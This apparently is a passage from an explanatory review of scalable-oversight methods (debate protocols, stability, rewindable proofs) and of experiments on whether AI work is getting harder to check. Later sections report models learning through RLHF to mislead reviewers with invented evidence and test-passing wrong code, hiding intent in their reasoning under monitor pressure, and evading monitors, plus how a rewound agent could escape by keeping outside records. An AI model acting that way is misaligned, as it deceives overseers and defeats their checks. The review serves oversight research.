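*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) offers a partial answer. In doubly-efficient debate, an honest debater must be able to win without much more computing than it takes to solve the problem. If the solution takes T steps, the honest debater needs roughly T log T, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

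The basic procedure has the same form as the one for circuits. The defender writes out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The challenger predicts what a person would say about each step and points to one where the defender is wrong. A person then judges only that step. The defender cannot hide an error, because the challenger can check every step itself.

Human judgements vary, so a second version uses probabilities. In the paper's example, an AI system reviews research on whether caffeine helps students learn and has to leave out badly designed studies. The defender might state a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in a given study. If the challenger disputes the figure, human raters look at the study, and the defender wins if close to 75% of them find a clear flaw.

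The number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but it can still be large. It grows with the square of K, a measure of how far the final conclusion can move when the probabilities of individual judgements move slightly. Even with K = 1, the published procedure has to distinguish 75% from about 75.2%, and its formula gives roughly 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, and the computer-checked version uses different ones, but measuring small differences in human opinion takes many judgements whatever the constants are. For an argument with a million steps, the method saves judgements only if K is well below 1,000, so conclusions that are sensitive to small changes in many judgements still require a large number of them.

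The debaters have a heavier burden, because they must produce an argument that a person could, with enough time, check from beginning to end. An AI system may reach an answer quickly through patterns it learned in training, even though an argument with steps people can check would be too long for any system to write. An honest system would then be unable to defend a correct answer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 follow-up by the same research group, considers a case where the checkable argument is as long as the system's entire training data.

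Debaters can shorten a debate by writing the short version of the argument first and expanding only the disputed step, but this brings back the obfuscated arguments problem. If a solution has 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 smaller ones, the full argument has a million steps, while this debate needs only about 2,000. However, the defender can now assert answers to the 1,000 larger steps without knowing whether they are true. If one is false and neither side can tell which, the challenger would have to expand them all, which means writing out the full million steps.

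One idea for preventing this is to test whether the defender can answer questions of the relevant kind. In the factoring case, the challenger could multiply two primes it chose and ask a fresh copy of the defender which ranges contain a factor. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, the challenger has exposed a false claim of knowledge. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also describes problems for which nobody can efficiently create an instance with a known answer. The copy could also say that it doesn't know, and nobody has worked out when that should count against the original. Prover-estimator debate, proposed in 2025, takes a different approach, which the next section explains.

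### Human judges and AI judges

Even short debates take up human time if there are many of them. Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts, so people would need to judge only some debates. It then matters whether AI judges learn as much from a debate as people do.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human judges with weaker AI models. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements. Each had three turns of at most 100 words, so a judge read no more than 600 words. The judges chose a statement before and after the debate.

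Across five experiments, the researchers analysed the decisions of 507 people who were not experts in these subjects. In the main debate group of 92 people, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one statement, sometimes the false one. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, but their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

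The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so random changes of mind would have improved its accuracy too. The individual changes are stronger evidence that debate helped. Debate corrected 19 of the 54 people who started out wrong and misled only 4 of the 38 who started out right. The single adviser corrected 16 of 39 and misled 18 of 41.

The AI judges in the table received no instruction about what to believe beforehand.

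| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Statistically significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Most of the AI models were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debate, probably because the relevant facts were in their training data, so the results don't show that people make better judges. But the models didn't consistently benefit from the debate, and an overseer needs that benefit most when the judge doesn't already know the answer.

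Carro and colleagues tried to create such cases by instructing models to start from a false belief about the topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. The researchers told the models both to keep to the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave good reasons, so some models may have been following instructions more than weighing arguments.

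The human judges' 57.6% is far below the 90% that Barnes and colleagues had aimed for. Combining the votes of three people who had read the same debate raised accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. But using three judges per debate takes three times as many reviewer hours, so a fixed budget would cover a third as many debates.

The questions were also short and factual. They involved no long chains of reasoning in which a debater could hide an error, so the experiment does not show how either kind of judge would handle an obfuscated argument.

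## What does it take to check arguments whose flaws are hard to find?

A judge who can check only a few steps of a long argument can still trust its conclusion if a false conclusion would need many false steps. An obfuscated argument may have just one false step in a thousand, which neither debater can find. Four methods published since 2025 therefore favour arguments whose conclusions hold even if some steps are wrong. Two are forms of debate, and two use no opposing debater.

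### How stable is an argument?

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey like the following to show when sampling is enough. Suppose an AI system claims that most of the 99 published studies of a drug show that the drug works, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, at most 49 studies support it, so the system must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. A checker who picks one of the 66 at random therefore has at least a 1/4 chance of finding an error, and checking ten would expose the false claim at least 96% of the time.

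If the system instead cites 50 of the 99 studies in support of the claim, one wrong study is enough to overturn it. Checking one of the 50 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error, and a checker who wants to be sure has to read them all.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) measures this difference with a number called *stability*, written here as r. If each supporting answer has at most a p% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most an r × p% chance of being wrong, for any p and however the errors coincide. A low r means a stable argument. The value of r is just under 4 for the 66 studies, 50 for the 50 studies, and k for an argument that needs all of its k subclaims to be true.

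Complexity theorists already called this quantity *fractional block sensitivity* and had a way to calculate it. Their method assigns each supporting answer a weight, so that any set of errors big enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the answers' weights is r. In the survey, each of the 66 studies gets a weight of 1/17, so r is 66/17, or about 3.9.

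A checker can also use the weights to decide which answers to sample. If the conclusion is false and the checker picks answers in proportion to their weights, each pick has at least a 1/r chance of finding a wrong one. The checker needs to know how the answers combine, but not which ones might be wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

In the debates described so far, the challenger has to name the faulty step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras removed that requirement. In their protocol, one AI system, the prover, defends an answer and breaks it into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only states how likely the subclaims are to be true, and the prover has to find a mistake in those probabilities.

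1. The prover answers a question yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the right answer is yes. A random draw with that probability gives a yes or a no, and the prover earns a small starting reward if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into k subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims. Another random draw picks one combination, which implies an answer to the original claim. On average, the prover gains if the new probabilities differ from the estimator's earlier one in the direction the prover named, and loses if they differ in the other direction.
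4. The prover picks one subclaim, and the debate repeats steps 2 and 3 for it. The stakes are r times higher in each new round.
5. After d levels of splitting, a person judges the last subclaim. The prover gains or loses the difference between the verdict and the estimator's probability, again depending on the direction it named.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

Suppose a conclusion depends on ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither the estimator nor the prover can identify it. The estimator can label the conclusion false and still give each subclaim a 90% probability of being true. These estimates are consistent because the conclusion requires all ten subclaims to be true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and choose whether its 90% is too high or too low. If it chooses "too low", it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so on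 average it gains nothing from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

An honest prover needs protection against an estimator that gives every claim a low probability. For a true claim with one level of splitting and r = 4, the starting reward is 1/16, the stake in the next round is 1/4 and the final stake is 1. The estimator saves the 1/16 by giving the claim a probability of zero. If its probabilities for the subclaims then imply that the claim is true, the prover collects 1/4 for the inconsistency. If they imply that the claim is false, stability guarantees that at least one of these probabilities is off by 1/4 or more. The prover picks that subclaim and collects at least 1/4 when the person rules on it.

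This protection fails for a fragile argument, such as one whose conclusion needs all 50 studies. The estimator can then doubt each study by just 2% and still deny the conclusion entirely. Doing so saves it about 0.06 (1/16) and loses it only 0.02 when a person rules on one study.

### What the theorem guarantees and what it costs

The main theorem has a completeness part and a soundness part. If the prover can answer all its subclaims and its arguments are stable, it earns at least 1/r^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, however dishonest, there is an estimator that holds its average earnings to

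a/r^(d+1) + h,

where a is the share of questions the prover answers correctly and h is a small slack. With r = 4 and d = 3, an honest prover earns 1/256. A prover that is right on 80% of questions earns at most 80% of that, plus the slack.

Soundness doesn't require stability. A suitable estimator limits a dishonest prover's reward however fragile and tangled its arguments are. Stability matters only for whether honest arguments are accepted.

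Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that if the slack is 1% of the honest reward, a prover playing its best strategy will be right on more than 95% of questions. The result also requires that, on nearly all questions, honest arguments are stable and the prover can answer their subclaims. With r = 4 and d = 3, each condition may fail on only about 0.004% of questions. Because the guarantee is an average over questions, a prover can still be wrong every time on a few of them.

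The estimator may need far more computing than the prover. The theorem's bound on its size grows in proportion to

k · 2^(3k) · n · d²/h²,

where n is the length of the question. Each additional subclaim multiplies this by about eight, because the estimator has to give a probability to every combination of answers, and the number of combinations doubles each time.

| Subclaims per step (k) | k · 2^(3k) |
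|---|---|
| 2 | 128 |
| 5 | 163,840 |
| 10 | about 11 billion |
| 20 | about 23 quintillion |

For a survey of 99 studies judged in one step, the factor has 92 digits.

The slack raises the estimator's bound because it has to be smaller than the honest reward. That reward shrinks by a factor of r with each level, so the 1/h² in the formula grows by a factor of r². With r = 4, an extra level multiplies the bound by 16, while checking every branch of the argument would multiply the work by k. By these formulas, the debate has an advantage on deep arguments only if each step has more than 16 subclaims, and with 17 the factor k · 2^(3k) is about 38 quadrillion. These are upper limits, and a trained estimator might need much less. But the theorem shows only that a good enough estimator exists. The proof constructs it with a procedure that uses the true answers at every step, so nobody could run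 it.

The main theorem in the first version contained an error about the difference between a subclaim's probability of being true by itself and its probability given the answers to other subclaims. A corrected version fixed the error in July 2026, and the formulas above come from that version.

For experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update of the prover, because the right estimator depends on the prover's current arguments. In their code review example, a reviewer often can't find a bug by reading but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for more tests there. The prover would then have to supply enough tests that the code probably works even if the estimator's confidence in any single test is low.

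### Letting the opponent reject fragile arguments

In October 2026, Li and colleagues found a simpler debate for the same class of problems. Its rules set a sensitivity limit r and a number of levels d in advance. The defender splits its claim into subclaims and answers each one, and it loses immediately if those answers don't imply the claim. The challenger then calculates the sensitivity of this step. If it is above r, the defender loses. Otherwise, the challenger picks one subclaim at random, using the weights described earlier, and the defender defends that answer in the same way. After d levels, a person judges the remaining subclaim, and the defender wins if the verdict matches its answer.

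With a limit of 4, a defender loses immediately if it rests its case on 50 of 99 studies, but can continue if it claims 66. If that claim is false, each level has at least a 1/r chance of leading to another false subclaim, so a single debate has at least a 1/r^d chance of exposing the defender's false claim.

With r = 4 and three levels, one debate has a 1 in 64 (4^3) chance of exposing a false claim. To expose it with 95% probability, the overseer would need to run the debate 191 times. At six minutes per verdict, that would take about 19 hours. Checking the whole argument would mean judging 970,299 (99^3) subclaims at the bottom level.

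The overseer could also run the debate once and rely on deterrence. A 1/64 chance of detection is enough if the penalty is more than 64 times the gain (the condition pF > g).

More volume barely increases this work. If the survey covered 999 studies and the defender said that 666 supported its claim, r would still be just under 4. Extra levels would add much more work, since going from three to six would raise r^d from 64 to 4,096. The defender can't add levels, though, because the rules fix the number beforehand. A system therefore gains nothing by making its argument longer, deeper or more delicate than the rules allow. But an honest system also loses if its argument needs more levels or a higher r than the rules allow.

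The challenger never has to work out which answers are wrong. In the survey, a short program could do the challenger's whole job by picking one of the 66 studies at random. Other ways of combining evidence may make the calculation harder, because the number of possible sets of errors doubles with each added subclaim.

Li and colleagues also prove stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate offers. Their guarantees hold for each question rather than on average, and each debater's best strategy is to follow the rules honestly, whatever the other does. The challenger doesn't have to adapt its strategy to each new defender, which should make training easier. The defender still has to know the answers to its own subclaims, 99 of them at each of the three levels in the example.

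### Why the cost can't fall much further

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol of this kind can do substantially better. If every step of an argument has a sensitivity of at least r, any checker that is right with probability 95% needs at least 0.9 · r^d verdicts, which is 58 in the example. This holds even if the checker can see the whole argument and has an honest AI to help it choose what to look at.

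The reason is similar to the one in the example of the survey with 50 studies. However the checker spreads its verdicts, there is some set of answers that it is unlikely to look at and that would overturn the conclusion if they were wrong. With m verdicts, its chance of looking at any answer in that set is at most m/r^d. If it looks at none of them, the debate goes exactly as it would for a true claim.

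The proof treats human judgement as a *black box*, meaning that a protocol can ask a person a yes-or-no question but can't use any knowledge of how the person reached the answer. Some famous results on interactive proofs avoid this limit by using the full program that computes an answer. They rewrite the program's steps as algebra, which lets a weak checker test the whole calculation at a few random points. Doing this for human judgement would require being able to "read the code" that produces it, which Li and colleagues consider implausible.

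The limit counts every verdict, including any that an AI challenger makes by predicting what a person would say. If its predictions are reliable, the challenger can do most of the checking and show a person only the subclaim it predicts they would reject. This is why doubly-efficient debate needs only one human verdict, but the computation it needs grows with the full size of the argument, which here is 970,299 subclaims.

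### Doing without an honest opponent

Debate relies on one or more of the AI systems arguing honestly, or at least following the rules. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that an overseer may have no system it can trust to do that. They study proofs in which a single untrusted AI system, the prover, has to convince a weak verifier.

Such proofs can't work for every kind of argument. In 2025, Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved that no such proof system works for every computation that consults a black box. Chen and colleagues explain that if a conclusion depends on a million unpredictable answers from the black box all being right, the verifier has to check all of them.

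Chen and colleagues therefore require the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its conclusion stays the same if at most a share e of the black box's answers change. They consider this natural for human judgement, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that one mistake could reverse doesn't mean much. If 66 of 99 studies support the conclusion, up to 16 answers can change without reversing the majority, so e is about 16%. If only 50 support it, one changed answer can reverse the majority, so e is zero.

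In their most efficient proof for robust computations, the prover lists every question for the black box and every answer. It sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of the list, which stops it from changing the list later, and then uses a standard cryptographic proof to show that the listed answers lead to the claimed conclusion. If the conclusion is false, more than a share e of the answers must be wrong. The verifier therefore picks 2/e entries at random, asks the prover to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the black box. With e = 10%, the verifier checks 20 answers and has at most about a 12% chance of missing every wrong one.

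This proof is secure only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) argues that relying on this is risky when the prover is a powerful AI system. It cites AI-discovered results from October 2026 that, if correct, would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. A proposed faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography depends on those results.

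Chen and colleagues also have proofs that are secure even against a prover with unlimited computing power. The verifier needs more time for these, and more answers if some questions depend on earlier answers. Another of their proofs relies on cryptography but needs only one query and no robustness, provided the black box follows a simple enough algebraic formula. A database can be put into that form, but nobody knows how to do this for a person's judgement.

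### Rewinding the model

The fingerprint keeps the prover from adjusting its answers after it sees what the verifier wants to check. Guan and colleagues do this without cryptography by using the overseer's control of the machine that runs the model. The overseer saves the model's state once the model has completed its list of answers, asks for one entry, and then restores the saved state before asking for each further entry. The model can't fit its second answer to its first, because after each restoration it has no record of the earlier question. Cross-examination in debate is similar when the questions go to an earlier copy of a debater.

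The model lists the answers and also encodes a record of the whole calculation, with enough redundancy that the verifier can test the record by reading a small number of entries. The verifier then compares a sample of the answers with the black box, and the sample size it needs is again proportional to 1/e. The proof is secure even against a model with unlimited computing power, and an honest model's work is only proportional to the length of the original calculation. The verifier must process a description of the calculation once beforehand, but can reuse the result for later inputs.

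This method fails if the model can store anything outside the state that the overseer restores. For instance, an agent able to write to a log file or message another process could keep a record of earlier questions. The overseer would therefore have to save and restore the agent's whole working environment, perhaps by running it in a virtual machine with no outside connections.

Guan and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits. The black box was an image classifier that sees only six pixels at a time, like the judge in Irving and colleagues' debate experiment. Each calculation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and took a majority vote on whether the image showed a given digit. The number of sets ranged from 256 to about 67 million.

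| | Result |
|---|---|
| Classifier answers the verifier checked (median) | 74 to 80 at every size |
| Classifier answers in the largest calculation | about 67 million |
| Size at which the verifier became faster than repeating the calculation | about 7 million answers |
| Verifier's time at the largest size | about an eighth of repeating the calculation |
| Prover's time at the largest sizes | about 60 times the calculation itself |

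The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion. The number of checks stayed level because the calculations were about equally robust at every size, with e around 0.3. If e were 1%, the same certainty would take about 2,800 checks. A classifier could do that many easily, but a person who needs six minutes for each would take 280 hours.

The experiment measured how much work the protocol takes more than how useful it is. Guan and colleagues chose 50 images whose votes were clear enough to be robust, and they note that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority without a prover by sampling about as many sets of pixels itself. The protocol is needed when a calculation uses the answers in a more complicated way or when the next question depends on earlier answers. They also did not count the work of saving and restoring the model, though restoring a large model means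 copying its whole state each time.

The prover's overhead, however, would probably be less than 60-fold in realistic uses. The classifier's answers were stored in a table, so looking one up took almost no time. If each answer had to come from a large model or a person, getting the answers would take most of the time.

### How the four methods compare

In the table, k is the number of subclaims per step, d the number of levels, r the sensitivity of each step, and e the share of answers that can change without affecting the conclusion. The single-prover entry describes the cryptographic version for robust computations.

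| Method | What the overseer must assume about the AI | Human verdicts | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prover-estimator debate | Training finds a good estimator for the current prover | One per debate, with about r^d debates for a useful training signal | The bound on the estimator grows with 2^(3k) |
| Sensitivity debate | The challenger follows the rules | About r^d | The defender answers k subclaims at each of d levels, in every debate |
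| Single-prover proof | The prover can't break the cryptography | About 1/e | The prover carries out the whole calculation, with a large overhead |
| Rewindable proof | The model has no memory outside the saved state | About 1/e | The prover's work is proportional to the whole calculation |

The last two columns diverge for a long argument. In the earlier three-level survey, with 66 of 99 subclaims supporting the conclusion at every step, a dishonest prover would need at least 17^3 = 4,913 wrong answers at the bottom level to reverse the conclusion. That is about 0.5% of the 970,299 answers at that level, so 1/e is about 200, compared with 64 for r^d. The prover in a single-prover or rewindable proof also has to produce all 970,299 answers, while the defender in a sensitivity debate gives 297 each time.

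In exchange, a single-prover or rewindable proof doesn't need an opponent. This is less of an advantage over the sensitivity debate when an ordinary program can do the challenger's job, as it can with majority votes. It is more of an advantage over prover-estimator debate, where the estimator has to be a capable AI system trained to play well.

The proofs also require somebody to write down in advance exactly how the answers combine into a conclusion. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem tasks that the overseer doesn't know how to specify. In the debates, the parties agree on a general rule, such as a majority vote or a requirement that every subclaim be true, and the prover or defender supplies the subclaims as it goes. This arrangement seems closer to how an overseer would review a research report.

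None of these methods corrects mistakes that people make consistently, because each treats a person's verdict on a small question as the truth. If reviewers reliably accept a certain kind of flawed study, a prover can build a stable argument out of such studies. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that future protocols need to address systematic human error.

### The price for honest work

Many honest arguments are fragile, as a mathematical proof is when one wrong step makes it fail. In the earlier example of a payment program reorganised in 1,024 edits, the claim was that no edit changes how the program treats payments. Splitting that claim in half gives a step with a sensitivity of 2, so after ten levels r^d is 2^10 = 1,024, the same as checking every edit. The claim that a code base contains no planted vulnerability has the same form. These methods therefore help least where one hidden fault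 can do the damage.

A sensitivity debate with a low limit rejects fragile arguments outright, and in prover-estimator debate an estimator can defeat them by raising small doubts about many subclaims. A single-prover or rewindable proof may still accept them, but its guarantee no longer applies, because a few wrong answers could have changed the conclusion and the verifier would probably not have sampled any of them. An overseer who uses such a proof has to establish separately that the calculation is robust.

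A task can easily fall outside the guarantee. Chen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that writes a long legal contract. If a single bad passage makes the contract unacceptable, the conclusion isn't robust. The overseer could instead ask whether at least 99% of the passages are correct, but a contract with 400 passages could then pass with four bad ones.

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider what this means for a company that wants to argue that its AI research agent is safe. They regard stability as a condition for usefulness more than for safety, because the protocol returns no answer when an argument isn't stable. They add that the protocol would not be very useful if this happened for a large share of questions. They also accept that the agent will make some mistakes, and limit their safety argument to settings where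 a small number of mistakes can't cause serious harm.

An honest system can sometimes make a fragile argument sturdier by adding evidence. Suppose a program works only if all 100 of its modules work, and each module has one test, which gives the wrong result 5% of the time. The chance that all 100 results are right is 0.6%. With five independent tests per module and a majority vote, the chance that all 100 votes are right is 89%.

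The improvement depends on the tests being independent. If all five share a blind spot, the vote is no better than a single test. Sensitivity assumes the worst pattern of errors, and by that measure the extra tests don't help at all, since r goes from 100 with one test per module to about 167 with five. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warn that an overseer who uses voting to make arguments stable also needs independence for safety, and that their protocol doesn't check for it. A system that writes its own tests could easily supply five that fail in the same way, intentionally or not.

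For mathematical claims, a better option is to require proofs that a computer can check, for example in the proof language Lean. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest this, and would keep debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. It doesn't matter how fragile a machine-checked proof is, because the computer checks every step without using any of the review budget. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended claim. For much ordinary software nobody has written such a statement, so an overseer who wants to know that no edit is bad still has to spend review budget checking every one.

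## Do AI systems already produce work that is harder to check?

Debate and the proof methods can't correct mistakes that people make consistently, so it matters whether AI systems learn to make the kinds of mistake that people overlook. Experiments since 2024 show that ordinary training can make models more likely to make such mistakes without anyone intending it. There is less evidence of systems doing this deliberately, and most of the extra review work that companies have measured comes from more output.

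### Training on human approval

Developers often train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the first model then learns to give answers with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this training makes mistakes harder to spot.

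Their reviewers had three minutes to judge a model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The researchers already knew which answers and programs were correct. For question answering, the researchers tried two ways of predicting human ratings, one built for this task and one from the public's preferences between chatbots.

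| Task | Reviewers' verdicts that were wrong, before and after RLHF | Wrong work that reviewers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering, task-specific ratings | 42.9%, then 58.5% | 41.0%, then 65.1% |
| Question answering, general ratings | 40.8%, then 48.2% | 46.7%, then 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3%, then 45.7% | Rose by 18.3 points |

RLHF raised reviewers' approval of the models' answers by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly changed how often the models were right. In the first row, reviewers choosing between two answers did worse than chance after RLHF. Their probability of spotting a wrong answer, q in the formula p = qB/(Nc), fell from 59% to 35%. This lowers the detection probability p as much as cutting the review budget B by two-fifths would.

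In a pilot for the programming task, reviewers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. After training, the model wrote partly wrong programs that still passed the reviewers' tests. The programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for. In question answering, the model learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence.

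All of this was a side effect of training, which rewarded whatever got past a quick check. Nobody had told the models to mislead. The researchers also tried a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. The probe did no better than chance here, although it had almost perfectly detected a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs on a cue. A detector that works on deception trained in on purpose may therefore miss errors that training has made persuasive.

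The models were small and are now old, and the reviews were short. The experiment doesn't show whether an hour of review would have exposed the errors, so it can't distinguish errors that take longer to find from errors that reviewers would miss even with more time.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a related side effect of RLHF. After this training, more than 80% of one model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace test set, its answers also contained more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). This supports Wen and colleagues only indirectly, because misleading language is not the same as an error that reviewers miss.

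### Training for work that is easy to check

Developers can also try to train models to write answers that are easy to check. In a *prover-verifier game*, one model (the prover) writes solutions, and a weaker one (the verifier) estimates how likely each is to be correct. Sometimes the prover must argue convincingly for a wrong answer. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, the prover then learns to persuade the improved verifier, and the two steps repeat. If the training works perfectly, the verifier accepts every correct solution the prover writes and rejects every argument for a wrong answer.

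This can make the prover less accurate. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues used such a game to train a model on school mathematics. The model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. They called the difference the *legibility tax*.

If a model is easier to check but less accurate, reviewers have to catch a larger share of its errors to let through the same number. On 100 problems, the easily checked model would give 40 wrong answers and the more accurate one 20. If reviewers catch half of the more accurate model's errors, ten get through. To let through only ten from the easily checked model, they would have to catch three-quarters of its errors, and they would still have 20 fewer correct answers to use.

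Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, propose separating solving from explaining. They first train a solver only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, then rewrites the solution to convince the verifier, but must keep the solver's final answer. An adversarial version of the translator receives the correct answer and writes a convincing case for a different one, so that the verifier can learn to reject such cases.

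The solver got 57.0% of test problems right by itself and 56.9% with the translator. A model trained in an ordinary prover-verifier game got 22.3%. This comparison may overstate the new method's advantage, because the ordinary prover could not reason before writing its proof. Kim and Lee think this could explain part of its low score.

The study didn't test whether people find the translated solutions easier to check. The solutions generally became shorter and more structured, which is encouraging. But the solver was wrong on 43% of the problems, and the translator rewrites wrong answers too. A test with human reviewers would need to show that they spot those errors more often after translation.

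The method may also work better for answers than for software. A clear explanation can show that a mathematical answer is right, however the solver found it. To check a program, the overseer has to know what the code itself does. A translator could make the code more readable, but somebody would have to check that the new version behaves the same way.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. An overseer who reads this text, or has another model monitor it, may catch cheating with much less effort than by checking the finished work. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique* describes a March 2025 OpenAI paper, which found that when training puts enough pressure on the written reasoning, models learn to hide their intent there instead of no longer cheating.

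This is closer to strategic behavior than Wen and colleagues' result, because the model's reasoning originally revealed an intention to misbehave. But training can produce the concealment without the model planning it, since the penalty applies only to cheating that the monitor detects.

Other kinds of training can make reasoning less informative even if nobody penalises its content. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained an open model to reason more briefly, as developers do to cut computing costs. An AI judge then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 on how complete and readable it was. On graduate-level science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48.

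In *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, a length penalty had a more drastic effect. The model had to track a series of coin flips, and the penalty pushed it into abbreviations that left its reasoning ambiguous. The researchers class the penalty as a reward that conflicts with the reasoning the task needs. In both experiments, the harm was a side effect of training. An overseer who penalises length to save reading time may likewise have less to read but be less likely to find a fault in it.

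Anwar and colleagues also developed a way to repair the damage. They reward a model when its reasoning makes its final output easier to predict than its other reasoning for the same prompt does. The training uses no monitor, so the model isn't learning to evade one. A further constraint discourages the model from giving words new private meanings.

For the shortened reasoning, this recovered 56% of the lost score on the science questions while keeping 80% of the saving in length. On competition mathematics it recovered only 24%. The researchers also repaired a small model that they had deliberately trained to evade a monitor on programming tasks:

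| | Cheating the monitor caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model trained to evade the monitor | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After the repair training | 37.4% | 3.9% |
| Repair training without the constraint | 54.5% | 20.1% |

Longer reasoning accounts for little of the improvement. When the researchers rewarded the model just for writing more, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating. Even after the repair, the monitor missed more than six in ten cases.

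*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tested three other training methods, one of which rewards the model according to a monitor's results. All three generally improved two measures of how well monitors could use the model's reasoning. The measures sometimes led to different conclusions about the same task, so a single score isn't enough to decide that monitors can safely rely on a model's reasoning.

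### What happens when people review an agent's work

Reviewers can also miss faults even when training hasn't made them harder to find. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that browses the web. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm. They worked from a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps, explanations and screenshots.

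In the first study, participants ran the agent themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them got the right answer.

The second study compared three kinds of summary of the agent's work. People recognised 39% of wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, but they took about a third longer per task with the list. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. When people accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

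The researchers then built a display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace. The third study compared this display with the ordinary trace.

| | Ordinary trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per task | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Time when the reviewer correctly rejected a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
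| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The study had so few participants that the gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance, and the researchers don't count it as meaningful. The time savings are uncertain too. The rise in misplaced confidence was the largest effect, though its true size could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to very large. One possible cause is that the display put a green tick beside any requirement the agent reported meeting, even when the agent was wrong.

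The agent was making ordinary mistakes, so none of this shows that it was strategically making its work harder to check. Checking was difficult partly because the full traces were long and repetitive, and partly because of how people judged a plausible record.

People can also become more confident in a wrong answer while checking it. Bowman and colleagues (2022) reported that people who could question a language model answered hard questions better than people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who sent the model more than one message were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants did well partly by answering what they already knew and deferring to the model on everything else. That strategy stops helping once the model can correctly answer every question its checker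 can. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't show that questioning the model did harm.

In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers each assess 48 answers from GPT-4 on law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They told participants that the AI was usually but not always right, and its actual accuracy was 75%. After reading each answer, participants spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of them also received AI-written suggestions about what to look up.

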